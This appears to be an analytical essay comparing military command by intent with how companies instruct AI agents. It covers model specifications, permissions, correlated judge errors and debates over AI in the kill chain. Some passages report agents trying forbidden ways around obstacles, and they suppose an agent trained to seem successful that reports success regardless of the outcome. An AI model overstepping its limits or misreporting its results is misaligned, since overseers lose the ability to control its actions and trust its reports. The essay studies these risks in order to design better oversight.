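AI companies face the same choice between detail and intent when they write general instructions for their models. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of. But it argues that nobody can write rules for every case, and that a rule without a good reason may teach the model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that does the person no good, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. Anthropic still keeps a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help make weapons of mass destruction. On long tasks, it wants Claude to avoid needless waiting but to be most willing to pause just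 before a destructive action.

OpenAI puts more weight on structure in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It ranks instructions by who gave them, so that a user can't override certain rules from OpenAI or an application's developer. It also explains the purposes behind its rules and asks models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. An agent working by itself should stay within an agreed scope, which includes what side effects are acceptable, and ask before going beyond it.

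Both companies have therefore ended up combining a purpose with some fixed limits, roughly as armies do. This suggests that the combination is practical, but neither document is experimental evidence, and a model can follow an excellent statement of intent badly.

Managers of AI agents have an advantage over army commanders in setting boundaries, because they can block forbidden actions as well as prohibit them. The battalion commander could only order the captain not to cross the railway, but the operations manager can give the agent an account that cannot delete records. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' tests tried forbidden ways around an obstacle, so important limits belong in the permissions as well as in the instructions.

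### How agents differ from subordinates

A commander who gives a captain freedom has usually seen her train, and the captain has spent years learning what her army's terms mean. An agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, and the company may replace the model next month with one that behaves differently. This weakens the case for trusting an agent like an experienced officer. But a company can have an agent rehearse a record migration a thousand times before the real one, more often than any army could have a captain rehearse taking a hill.

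An agent's motives are also harder to judge than an officer's. A commander can guess that an officer wants promotion or wants to bring her soldiers home. Developers shape an agent's behaviour through training, but they can't yet reliably check what it has learned to aim for. If training has rewarded an agent for seeming to succeed, it could give a perfect backbrief and then report success whatever happened. Changing an agent's training is the equivalent of changing people's rewards to remedy their reluctance, but the manager who assigns the task usually can't retrain the agent. She can inspect its results and limit its permissions.

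Copies of one model also share its mistakes. Suppose a planner misreads an instruction 10 per cent of the time, and a separate judge overlooks such a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets past both in 1 per cent of cases. If the judge is a copy of the planner and shares its misunderstanding half the time, the figure is 5.5 per cent (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). To reduce this risk, Zuzuárregui and Carpin used another company's model as the judge. They also kept the planner and the specification writer apart, because letting them share more than the number of tasks biased the results, but both still used the same model.

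An ordinary agent can now reconsider its whole plan after every action, which was impractical for Shakey. Its reports arrive in seconds, so an answer is less likely to be out of date, which strengthens the case for asking. But a person still has to read the reports. Deciding 1,200 pairs of duplicates at 30 seconds each would take the manager ten hours, so the agent should sort them into a few types and ask about each type once.

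An agent also does damage faster. At 1,000 records a minute, it can spoil 60,000 in an hour, so a checkpoint after the first 1,000 records is much better than one after the first hour. Constant replanning can also lead an agent away from the approved plan through a series of changes that each look harmless. The agent can rearrange its own steps freely, but it should get approval before changing the goal or a boundary, or adding a step it can't reverse.

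### Command, control and the kill chain

People hold all the responsibility for what AI agents do, since nobody can court-martial a model or end its career. Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions about what this means for war.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armies should move from controlling machines to commanding them. The usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons has been for "meaningful human control", which they say assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and will become a handicap as robots grow more capable and numerous. A human commander would instead set the intent, acceptable risk and constraints, and then monitor progress. In their view, whether a machine can meet several of the principles of mission command depends on what it does and how its role relates to those of the people around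 it.

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) objects to the same qualities that would make an agent a good subordinate. In one of the paper's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent decides which sensors to consult, how far to trust each of them and what counts as evidence, such as a patch of blue in three camera feeds that matches the hostage's clothes. It then gives a probable answer. A person may still approve the next step, but the agent has already made most of the judgements on which that approval depends. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future, but accepts that other military uses may be compatible with human control.

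The two sides largely agree about what agents do but disagree about whether a person who sets the intent and the limits has exercised enough judgement. Human staff officers also filter the evidence before a general sees it, so filtering alone can't be the objection. But a general can ask a staff officer why she ignored a report and hold her to the answer, and both have a duty under the law of war. Davidovic has the better argument where the agent's interpretation decides who will be killed. Command by intent is easier to defend when a robot carries supplies or searches for survivors, because people can check the result and correct most mistakes.

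The company with the duplicate records has a milder version of the problem. If the agent reports that it has found 1,140 safe mergers and asks to go ahead, the manager can say yes without having judged any of them. To judge them, she would need to see a sample that includes the doubtful pairs, such as the bakery's two accounts, and the agent's reason for treating each pair as one customer.
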